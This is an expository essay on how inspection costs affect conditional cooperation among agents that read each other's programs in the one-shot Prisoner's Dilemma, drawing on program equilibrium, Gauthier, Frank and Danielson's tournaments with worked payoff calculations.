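# The cost of checking: conditional cooperation among agents that must pay to read each other's programs

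## The Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One proposed solution is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with those who will cooperate in return and defecting against everyone else. When the game is played only once, a conditional cooperator has no past behaviour to go on, so it has to examine the other player directly (its character, its rules, its source code) to work out what that player will do. This takes time and computation. Most of the theory assumes that this work doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and much less of it asks what happens to conditional cooperation when it does.

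### The one-shot game

Most accounts credit the Prisoner's Dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story for an audience of Stanford psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor settles for token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent counts as cooperation, and confessing counts as defection.

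Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The standard payoffs, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls traditional, are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

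| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Row can see this without predicting Column's choice or knowing Column's payoffs. Column is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1.

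A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, since the equilibrium gives each player 1 when both could have had 3.

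In the plain game, even a perfect forecast of the other player's action doesn't help, because defecting is the best reply to either action. David Hume described a version of this problem two centuries before RAND. One farmer's corn is ripe today, his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each could use the other's help. The first farmer will know whether his neighbour helped him before he decides whether to help in return. But even if he was helped, he prefers to refuse, since he gets 5 by refusing rather than 3 by helping. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help today, so both lose their harvests.

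### From choosing an action to choosing an agent

The first mover in Hume's story can't see the rule by which the second will respond. Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such rules systematically, supposed that the rule could be visible. Column chooses among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite of Row. Row then chooses a response to each rule. Suppose Column picks imitation, and Row's policy is to cooperate with an imitator and defect against the other three rules. Both cooperate and get 3. If Row defects instead, Column imitates the defection and Row drops to 1. If Column switches to another rule, Row defects, and Column gets 1 at best. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium outcome.

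The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an obvious objection. If Column's rule is just an intention, Row has little reason to believe in it, because once Row has committed to cooperating, Column would do better to drop the intention and take the payoff of 5. The objection no longer applies if the players choose agents to act for them and no one can reconsider afterward. A conditional strategy is then an algorithm that defines a kind of player. Peter Danielson took this view in his tournaments of moral programs, and computer scientists later formalized it.

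*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. They play a program game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then picks an action in the underlying game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes this as two stacked games, with agents playing the lower one and their designers playing the upper one. The designers are the ones who can gain by changing their choices.

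A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one alone. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two programs and U₁(p₁, p₂) for player 1's payoff when they run against each other. The pair is a program equilibrium if, for every other program q that player 1 could submit,

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂),

and the same holds for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the upper game.

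Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents can read each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that if both programs ignore their input and always defect, neither agent can get more than 1 by switching programs. But there are now other equilibria, including mutual cooperation. Agents can sustain it with an exact-match program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, because a copy gets 3 from it and any other program gets at most 1. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as programs, as well as software.

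If the programs learn nothing about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues prove a stronger result. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then the equilibria in which players don't randomize over programs have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, however much else the programs reveal. For example, a program tested on a fixed list of inputs can behave well on all of them and differently on others. A quick inspection may therefore be useless. To support cooperation, an inspection has to reveal something about what the other program will do in the actual game.

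### Comparing, proving, running

Programs can inspect each other by comparing text, searching for a proof, or running a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares these approaches.

The exact-match program compares text, which is simple and fast but very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself because the copy has an irrelevant comment added to its code.

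A program can instead look for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot, the best-known program of this kind, cooperates if it finds one. Small differences in how the programs are written no longer matter, but the method requires proving theorems about the opponent, which may not be possible if the opponent is a large neural network.

Simulation means running the opponent's program to see what it does. This works on programs that nobody can interpret, provided that they stop.

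Two programs that read each other may never reach an action. If each works by running the other, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1 and so on forever, a regress that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by admitting only programs without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows another solution, which is to assign a default action, such as defection, to any program that fails to halt. Some pairs of rules are incompatible however the agents inspect each other. If one agent's rule is to do what the other does, and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both.

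### Four ways to put computation into the model

In their review of related work, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, note that the literature on program equilibrium takes access to the other player's code to be free, with one exception, a model by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Outside that literature there are more examples. Between them, the models that do restrict or charge for computation use four devices:

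- A fixed fee. In the leading example of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a company's AI assistant in a sandbox before she trusts it with her $100,000 of savings. The fee is the same whatever the programmer finds. If c is the inspection cost, measured in payoff units, an agent that inspects and then reaches mutual cooperation gets 3 − c under the standard payoffs.
- A fee that grows with the work. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, have each player choose a machine, and attach to each machine and input a number for its complexity, such as running time or memory. The player's payoff depends on that number as well as on the actions. An easy opponent can then cost less to check than a hard one.
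- Discounting by running time. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps its program took and δ is slightly below 1. He suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate a program that spends a trillion steps securing the 3 for mutual cooperation keeps about 37 per cent of it, or 1.10. At 1.1 trillion steps it has done no better than mutual defection reached almost at once.
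- A hard limit. The proof-searching programs of Critch and colleagues examine every possible proof up to some length k, the proof budget, and then stop. Nothing in the payoffs depends on how long they searched.

### A limit and a price

A limit makes some checks impossible, while a cost leaves them possible but perhaps not worth doing. Halpern and Pass trace the two ideas to separate lines of research. Abraham Neyman began the first in 1985 by bounding what players can compute, and Ariel Rubinstein began the second in 1986 by making complexity count against a player's payoff.

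Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and match it with a program that always defects. If the first program can search only for proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates and gets 0, because even a proof of something this obvious doesn't fit. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds a proof, defects, and gets 1. Being willing to pay more for checking would not have helped the version with the ten-character budget.

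Halpern and Pass illustrate the cost of computation with a guessing game. A player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If it isn't, then for large enough numbers the work costs more than the extra dollar it can earn, so a sensible player passes even though they could find the answer.

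Charging for computation can also make shortcuts worthwhile. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) uses the same game to justify a "quick-and-dirty" algorithm that is typically right and passes if it doesn't find an answer soon. The game's payoffs can justify an even simpler program. Answering beats passing on average whenever the answer is right more than 1,001 times in 1,002. Beyond about 2,900 bits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so a program that prints "composite" without looking at its input earns more on average than one that passes. The value of a careful test therefore depends on how well a player could do without one.

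A limit on computation and a charge for it change equilibria differently. Under a limit, a program that fits inside it loses nothing by running unnecessary steps, so nobody gains by deleting a check that never alters the program's action. Under a charge, deleting that check raises the player's payoff, so an arrangement that looked stable can stop being an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that a small charge can leave rock-paper-scissors with no Nash equilibrium at all. They charge 1 for a strategy that always plays the same move and 2 for a strategy that randomizes. Any player who randomizes could instead always play one move from the mix that does at least as well against the opponent, and save 1, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, whoever isn't winning can switch to the move that wins, so no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either.

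These models usually leave out the cost of finding the best machine. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which machine is best for them. They add that a cost for switching machines is easy to include, and that players who face one may forgo very small gains. For example, a player might not bother to write a new program that saves only a few steps.

### The test for a costly check

In any program game, the two programs that require the least computation read nothing. One always defects, and the other, the unconditional cooperator, always cooperates. A conditional cooperator requires more computation than either because it cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it, including the unconditional cooperator. If inspection carries a fixed fee c, two conditional cooperators that inspect each other get 3 − c each, which is more than the 1 they would each get from mutual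 defection as long as c is less than 2.

A scheme of conditional cooperation can beat mutual defection without being an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program against the same opponents, including one that checks less, checks more quickly or doesn't check at all. So a scheme is not an equilibrium if, given the other players' programs, some player could earn the same payoff from the game at a lower checking cost. That player would gain by switching programs, and one then has to ask what happens to cooperation when the others switch too.

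## Gauthier and Frank: recognizing a cooperator imperfectly and at a price

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that a self-interested person has reason to keep agreements in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even when breaking them would bring a higher payoff. How widely the argument applies depends on how well people can tell a cooperator from a defector. Gauthier assigns probabilities to their success in doing so, but doesn't include a cost of checking. The economist Robert Frank, who approached the same problem through the emotions, assumes that people must pay to find out whom they are dealing with.

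### Choosing a disposition

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces Gauthier's argument back to Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole claims that it can be reasonable to break an agreement when doing so is to one's advantage. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) explains that Gauthier responds by asking instead what type of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximizer keeps an agreement only if keeping it gives her the best expected outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it never does, so she defects. A constrained maximizer will keep an agreement for its own sake in certain situations.

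The constrained maximizer is willing to join a common plan if she would do at least as well with everyone following it as with everyone looking after themselves, and if it gives her roughly what a rational bargain would. Mutual cooperation easily meets both conditions. But before cooperating, she estimates the chance, s, that the other person will do his part. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating gives her an expected 3s, which she compares with the 1 she would get if nobody cooperated, so she cooperates when s is above one third. She doesn't compare 3s with what she would get by defecting, which is always more. She is a conditional cooperator, and she cooperates even with people who would have cooperated anyway, which Danielson thought a mistake.

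Suppose first that people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so he gets 1 from every meeting and never the temptation payoff of 5. A constrained maximizer also gets 1 when she meets a straightforward maximizer, but she gets 3 when she meets someone like herself. She never does worse than a straightforward maximizer, and she does better if there is at least one other constrained maximizer to meet.

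If people are opaque, the result reverses. Others treat the two types alike, so the straightforward maximizer gets everything the constrained one gets and also gains by exploiting people. Real people are somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks humans are fully transparent, but we predict each other well enough to count as "translucent", and firms or countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

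### The translucency condition

Koons (1994) puts the argument for translucent people in plain words: others are more likely to take me for a constrained maximizer if I really am one. To find out how much more likely it has to be, Gauthier rescales the payoffs so that successfully exploiting someone is worth 1 and cooperating with an exploiter is worth 0. Mutual non-cooperation is worth u and mutual cooperation v, with u less than v and both between 0 and 1. Three probabilities describe the population:

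- r is the share of people who are constrained maximizers.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator, and he exploits her.

In every other case both people defect and get u. The constrained maximizer therefore starts from u, gains v − u whenever she meets her own kind and they recognize each other, and loses u whenever a defector fools her. Her expected payoff is

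u + rp(v − u) − (1 − r)qu.

The straightforward maximizer also starts from u. He gains 1 − u whenever he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, so he expects

u + rq(1 − u).

Constraint pays if her total is higher than his. Taking u from both sides and dividing by rq(v − u) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u / (r(v − u)).

The term (1 − u)/(v − u) compares what a person gains by exploiting someone with what she gains by cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side is the damage defectors do to her, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u = 1/3, v = 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p/q must exceed 3, meaning that constrained maximizers must succeed in cooperating with each other more than three times as often as defectors succeed in fooling them. The ratio must exceed 11 if only one person in ten is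 constrained, and 2 even if almost everyone is.

On Gauthier's scale, the standard payoffs become u = 0.2 and v = 0.6, which makes the condition a little easier to meet. The ratio p/q must exceed 2.5 when half the population is constrained, and 6.5 when a tenth is.

Gauthier's formula leaves out accidental exploitation, which happens when only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the formula by including it. This can help Gauthier. Suppose that everyone judges everyone else correctly with the same probability, that the judgments are independent, and that half the population is constrained. With the standard payoffs, Gauthier's condition requires about 77 per cent accuracy, but counting accidents lowers this to about 68 per cent. An accident gives one constrained maximizer 5 and the other 0, and the average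 of 2.5 is better than the 1 that each gets from mutual defection.

These calculations assume that people can read each other at no cost, with the accuracy given by p and q. Suppose instead that recognition costs c per meeting. Only the constrained maximizer pays it, since the straightforward maximizer defects whoever he is facing. With the standard payoffs, p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and half the population constrained, the constrained maximizer gets 1.75 before paying for recognition and the straightforward maximizer gets 1.20. If recognition costs more than 0.55, the constrained maximizer would do better to stop looking and defect. This limit is well below the 2 that two conditional cooperators could each pay if they were sure to meet each other.

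Franssen's more serious complaint is that the argument works only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's chooser takes r as given, but if she is rationally choosing a disposition, presumably everyone else is too, and r depends on what they choose. With the same p and q, and no payoff deducted for recognition, constraint does better than defection once about 8 per cent of the population is constrained, and worse below that. If everyone reasoned this way, r would not stay at one half. Frank's model lets the population change.

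### Frank's price on scrutiny

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with blushing. A blush can embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but being known as a person who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. Frank studies situations in which people need to commit themselves to something they won't want to do later. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells one of his examples, in which two friends are considering opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books, and either could easily cheat. If both have consciences that would make cheating unpleasant, and each can see this in the other, they can go ahead.

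*Passions Within Reason* (1988) develops the idea at book length. A person benefits from a conscience only by finding others who have one, which takes effort. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank first imagines that every defector is born with a D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other. Under the standard payoffs they would get 1 while cooperators got 3, so defectors would die out. At the other extreme, if nobody could tell the types apart however hard they tried, people would pair at random. If r is the share of cooperators, a cooperator would get 3r on average and a defector 5r + (1 − r), which is always more, so cooperators would die out.

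Now suppose a cooperator can pay c to examine possible partners and be sure of finding another cooperator. She gets 3 − c if she pays and 3r if she takes her chances. Paying is worthwhile only if r is below 1 − c/3. With c = 0.6, the dividing line is at 80 per cent cooperators, and average payoffs on either side of it look like this:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who checks | Cooperator who doesn't | Defector |
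|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.0, since cooperators check |
| 90 per cent | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.6, since nobody checks |

When 90 per cent of people are cooperators, checking isn't worthwhile, because it lowers the checker's payoff by 0.6 and guards against a loss that happens one time in ten. So nobody checks, defectors do extremely well, and their numbers grow. When the share of cooperators drops below 80 per cent, checking becomes worthwhile. Defectors are then left to deal with each other, and cooperators recover. The population therefore settles at 80 per cent cooperators and 20 per cent defectors.

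If c rises to 1.5, the mixture moves to half cooperators and half defectors. As Frank concluded, a higher cost of detection means more defectors. This holds until c reaches 2. Above that, cooperation disappears, because a cooperator who checks gets less than the payoff of 1 that defectors get from each other.

Frank's result and Gauthier's condition seem to conflict because they compare the careful cooperator with different alternatives. Gauthier compares her with a defector, so recognition is worth more when there are more constrained maximizers to cooperate with. Frank compares her with a cooperator who doesn't bother to look, and her care is worth less over that alternative as defectors get rarer. Gauthier never has to make this second comparison because his agents choose between only two dispositions.

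In Frank's account, all the cooperators start and stop checking together. This leaves out free-riding on inspection, in which some people cooperate without ever checking and rely on others' checks to keep defectors away.

### Choosing partners

Much of this depends on Frank's agents being able to choose their partners. In a plain Prisoner's Dilemma you can't, so if you discover that your partner is a defector, the best you can do is defect too and get 1 instead of 0. For someone who would never exploit a cooperator, and who would cooperate with everyone if he didn't check, checking is then worth only 1 − r. With partner choice it is worth 3(1 − r), because someone who spots a defector can find a better partner. If checking costs 0.6, agents who couldn't choose partners would stop checking once cooperators passed 40 per cent of the population, half the share that Frank's agents can sustain.

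The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can decline to play, and both then get a payoff between P and R. Declining is a better reply to a defector than defecting, so defection no longer dominates and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Some of the cooperation in Frank's model may therefore be due more to the option to decline than to the players' skill at reading faces.

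### Faking it

Harrington (1989) soon objected to Frank's paper in a comment with the same title, and Frank (1989) replied. Binmore (2006) was still complaining, with "a weary sense of déjà vu", about the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions, an idea he finds in both Frank and Gauthier.

If blushing wins trust, an agent does best by blushing without having a conscience. Making the signal harder for defectors to give doesn't solve this, because a mutation would spread if it let defectors give the signal as easily as cooperators do. In Gauthier's terms, q would rise until constraint was no longer worthwhile.

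One reply is that observers can improve too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that natural selection will favor more investment in scrutiny the more harm cheats do to those who meet them. It adds that investment in manipulation should likewise grow with the gains from cheating. The two abilities could stay evenly matched despite heavy investment on both sides, or one could outgrow the other. Even if they stayed matched, cooperators would have to keep investing in checks that never got better at catching defectors.

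Experiments also suggest that people can tell something about each other's dispositions. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers talked briefly, knowing that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and then predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more studies of this kind and reanalyzed all the known replications, and the result held up. This is good evidence against the view that dispositions are completely hidden, because the participants had a reason to deceive each other. But beating chance may not be enough to make cooperation the better strategy. In the example with equal numbers of the two types, people who judged correctly 60 per cent of the time would still do better as defectors, even with accidents counted.

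### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the calculation does come out in favour of constraint. Two constrained maximizers have met and recognized each other, and one of them must now act. Why shouldn't she defect, if she could still get 5 by doing so?

Gauthier answers that if it was rational to adopt the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Darwall (2022) points out that this argument depends on moving from the claim that agents would do better to accept constrained maximization as their theory of rational conduct to the claim that it is the correct theory. The first claim is about the effects of believing something, and it doesn't obviously support the second. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence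 may still be irrational.

It is also hard to say what such a disposition would be. It might be a mechanism that its owner can't switch off. That would explain why she cooperates without giving her a reason to, and it would remove the free choice that Mintoff takes to be part of the problem (he says neither player has the rope and strong sailors that held Odysseus to his mast). Or it might be a new set of preferences, so that she now simply likes keeping agreements. Then she most wants to cooperate, and she is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Frank can accept either description, since he is explaining why people have consciences and doesn't need to show that self-interest gives a reason for each honest act. Gauthier did need to show that, and by 2013 he had stopped describing his social contract in terms of constrained maximization.

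Programs can't reconsider, so the worry about the later act mostly doesn't apply to them. But recognizing a cooperator still takes resources, and a good fake is still possible.

### Translucent players

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) derives cooperation from a weaker assumption, without having players choose a disposition. A player who intends to cooperate believes that if she switches to defecting, the other person will notice with probability α, and that anyone who notices will defect. If nobody notices anything, she expects the other person to cooperate with probability β.

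In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player some amount e and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If she goes ahead and cooperates, she expects βb − e. If she defects, she saves e, but she gets the benefit only if her change of mind goes unnoticed, so she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better exactly when

αβb > e.

This fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger. By the same reasoning, under the standard payoffs, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by cooperating only if α is above one half. If β is 0.8, α must be above 0.56. If β is one third or lower, even certain detection is not enough, because cooperating then gives her no more than the 1 she could get from mutual defection. Gauthier's constrained maximizer had the same cut-off of one third.

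Capraro and Halpern stress that whether a player cooperates depends only on her beliefs, not on what the other person actually does. To explain why strangers cooperate anonymously over computers, where there are no faces to read, they suggest that people carry over habits and beliefs from ordinary life. They cite research by Gilovich and colleagues showing that liars overestimate how easily others can see through them. This sort of cooperation doesn't require anyone to inspect anyone else, but it lasts only as long as people believe that others might see through them. Capraro and Halpern contrast their model, in which information is free, with "games with espionage", in which one player can buy noisy information about what the other plans to do.

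## Danielson's tournaments of moral programs

Writing a constrained maximizer as a computer program requires specifying how it works out whom to trust, a step that a philosophical description can leave out. Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, took advantage of this in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he turned dispositions like Gauthier's into short programs and entered them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. His moral programs did better than their amoral competitors, as Gauthier would have hoped, but the most successful kind was one that Gauthier considered a "moral monster".

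### Meeting only once

Danielson was following the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had run two well-known tournaments in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, reports that Danielson spent most of a weekend writing a program he was sure would beat Tit for Tat, and failed.

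Even so, Danielson didn't think Tit for Tat had anything to do with morality. It gives up a gain now to get larger gains later, which a selfish player would also do. To find out whether morality can achieve something that selfishness can't, he had his programs meet only once. To give them something to base their choices on, he gave each program access to the other's strategy.

Danielson wrote the programs in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes his remark that Prolog comes close to a philosopher's dream, an "automatic argument testing machine". It also quotes his complaint that the standard theory defines rational choice as unconstrained choice, which makes morality irrational by definition.

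To do well in such a tournament, a program must be able to reach a decision against many different opponents, including copies of itself, and its decisions must earn good payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these criteria as somewhat vague. Nigel Howard could compare a conditional rule with every alternative at the same level of his scheme, but Danielson allowed any program to meet any other. Nobody can test a program against all possible programs, so a good score always depends partly on which opponents entered.

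### Programs that never move

The obvious way to write a conditional cooperator is to have it run the other program and cooperate if the result is "cooperate". This works against simple opponents. It cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, which immediately returns "cooperate", and defects against an unconditional defector, which returns "defect".

When the naive conditional cooperator plays a copy of itself, each program runs the other in an endless regress, and neither reaches the line that picks an action. So the program can't deal with another conditional cooperator, the partner it most needs to recognize for Gauthier's argument to work. Philosophers call such a pair incoherent.

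Sometimes the problem is that more than one outcome fits both programs' rules. If each program's rule is to do what the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect, and running them doesn't determine which. If each program's rule is to do the opposite of the other, two outcomes fit again, with one program cooperating and the other defecting.

Howard avoided these loops by arranging rules in levels and letting each rule respond only to rules on the level below. Philipps, a legal philosopher in Munich, sets out a similar scheme:

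- Level 0 contains the two plain actions, cooperate and defect.
- A level 1 rule gives a response to each action. There are four such rules, and one of them is Gauthier's: cooperate with cooperation and defect against defection.
- A level 2 rule gives a response to each of the four level 1 rules, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them.
- A level 3 rule gives a response to each of those 16, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

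In this scheme no rule has to refer to itself. But two agents with the same rule are on the same level, so strictly speaking neither rule gives a response to the other. Philipps thinks that two of Gauthier's cooperators can still cooperate, because either can safely go first and the other will follow. In a tournament where both programs must choose without waiting for each other, they still need some way to start cooperating.

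### Reading without running

As an early solution, the philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that a cooperator look for a visible feature that tends to go with a cooperative disposition. MacDonald (1996) describes this proposal and Holly Smith's reply that an agent could display the feature and defect anyway. Frank's blushing cooperators have the same problem if defectors learn to blush.

Danielson's solution was to have the program examine the other's decision procedure itself, but only its form. In MacDonald's summary, the program should mention the other's procedure without using it. It reads the code as text without running it, perhaps looking for a rule that makes cooperation conditional. Because the text is finite, the reading ends. If two such programs meet, each finds a conditional rule in the other's code, and both cooperate.

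The resulting programs only approximate the ideal constrained maximizer, which would cooperate with any agent that would cooperate if it did. A program that judges by form can only recognize the forms its author thought of, so it may misjudge an opponent that behaves well but has unusual code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Danielson's version can't play coherently against every opponent. But it cooperates with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and it defects against unconditional defectors. Whenever it can play coherently, it seems guaranteed to get at least the mutual defection payoff.

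This solution depends on the code being genuine and complete. Paul Viminitz objected in 1996 that an agent might seem transparent while hiding a treacherous part of its procedure. He thought Danielson could rule this out only by stipulating that each agent knows in advance how much computational space its opponent has, so that it can tell whether anything is missing.

MacDonald replies that Danielson's main claim is conditional: if agents are transparent, they can cooperate without looping. He adds that the actual programs have no advance knowledge, and that it would be odd to credit "four lines of Prolog" with knowledge. They can rely on what they read because their world doesn't allow a false display, just as an elephant can't pass for a mouse when someone examines it. This is a good defence of the tournament, but it depends on rules that guarantee the code is reliable, and agents elsewhere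 may have to use resources to get that guarantee.

Viminitz also suggests that, because human brains are small, keeping up a false appearance of cooperativeness may not be worth the energy. MacDonald doubts this, since people nearly always find ways to hide their intentions. Under the standard payoffs, a faker that fools a conditional cooperator gets 5, while an honest agent in its place gets 3. Faking would therefore have to reduce the faker's payoff by more than 2 each time before honesty did better, and by even more if the honest agent also had to give up some of its payoff to read its partner.

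### The reciprocal cooperator

Danielson saw that when programs can read each other, Gauthier's conditional cooperator misses an opportunity. It cooperates with unconditional cooperators, even though they would cooperate with it whatever it did. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator defects against them and gets the payoff of 5. It cooperates only if it has to in order to get the other agent's cooperation.

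Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditionally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price to everyone who will pay it, while the reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how each of Danielson's two programs fares against the others. The table below gives the complete results at the standard payoffs. Each cell shows the row program's action and score, and the last column adds up the scores.

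| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | defects, 5 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | cooperates, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 3 | 10 |
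| Reciprocal cooperator | defects, 5 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 3 | 12 |

The reciprocal cooperator beats the conditional cooperator by 2 points, all of which come from exploiting the unconditional cooperator. It beats the unconditional defector by 4 points, because it scores 3 rather than 1 against both conditional and reciprocal cooperators.

The reciprocal cooperator gets the highest score that any program could get against each of these four opponents. A program can get at most 5 from an unconditional cooperator and at most 1 from an unconditional defector. The other two opponents defect against any program that defects against them, so the most a program can get from either is 3.

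Different opponents would change the result. Philipps points out that a level 3 rule could single out reciprocal cooperators and defect against them, as someone who found them monstrous might want to do. For example, a program could cooperate with unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and copies of itself, but defect against unconditional defectors and reciprocal cooperators. If one such program joins the tournament, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators tie for first place with 13 points each. If two join, the conditional cooperator wins by 16 to 14. The added program lowers its own score by defecting against a reciprocal cooperator, because it gets 1 point when it could have had 3.

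Danielson later edited the collection *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*. In a review of it, Orr points to an essay defending Axelrod's theorem that no kind of agent is best regardless of what the other agents are like. Danielson seems to have been moving toward this view by the end of *Artificial Morality*. *Rational Choice for Machines* quotes him as saying that the way a player chooses his principles serves him better than any particular act or principle.

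### The "moral monster"

Gauthier replied to Danielson that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster. It cheats innocent agents because it can rely on them to do nothing wrong.

According to Philipps, Danielson answered on moral grounds, with an evolutionary argument, though he could have answered that he was only asking what was rational. Defectors prey on unconditional cooperators, so conditional cooperators who support unconditional cooperators indirectly support defectors too. A society of reciprocal cooperators pushes out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Philipps, borrowing from Gauthier's side of the debate, compares this to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

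The score table can show when this argument works. Take a population that is 50 per cent unconditional cooperators and 20 per cent unconditional defectors. The remaining 30 per cent are either all conditional cooperators or all reciprocal cooperators. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average payoffs are:

| | The 30 per cent are conditional cooperators | The 30 per cent are reciprocal cooperators |
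|---|---|---|
| The 30 per cent themselves | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Unconditional defectors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In the first population, defectors do best and will spread. In the second, reciprocal cooperators do best, so Danielson is right that their harshness can keep defectors from spreading.

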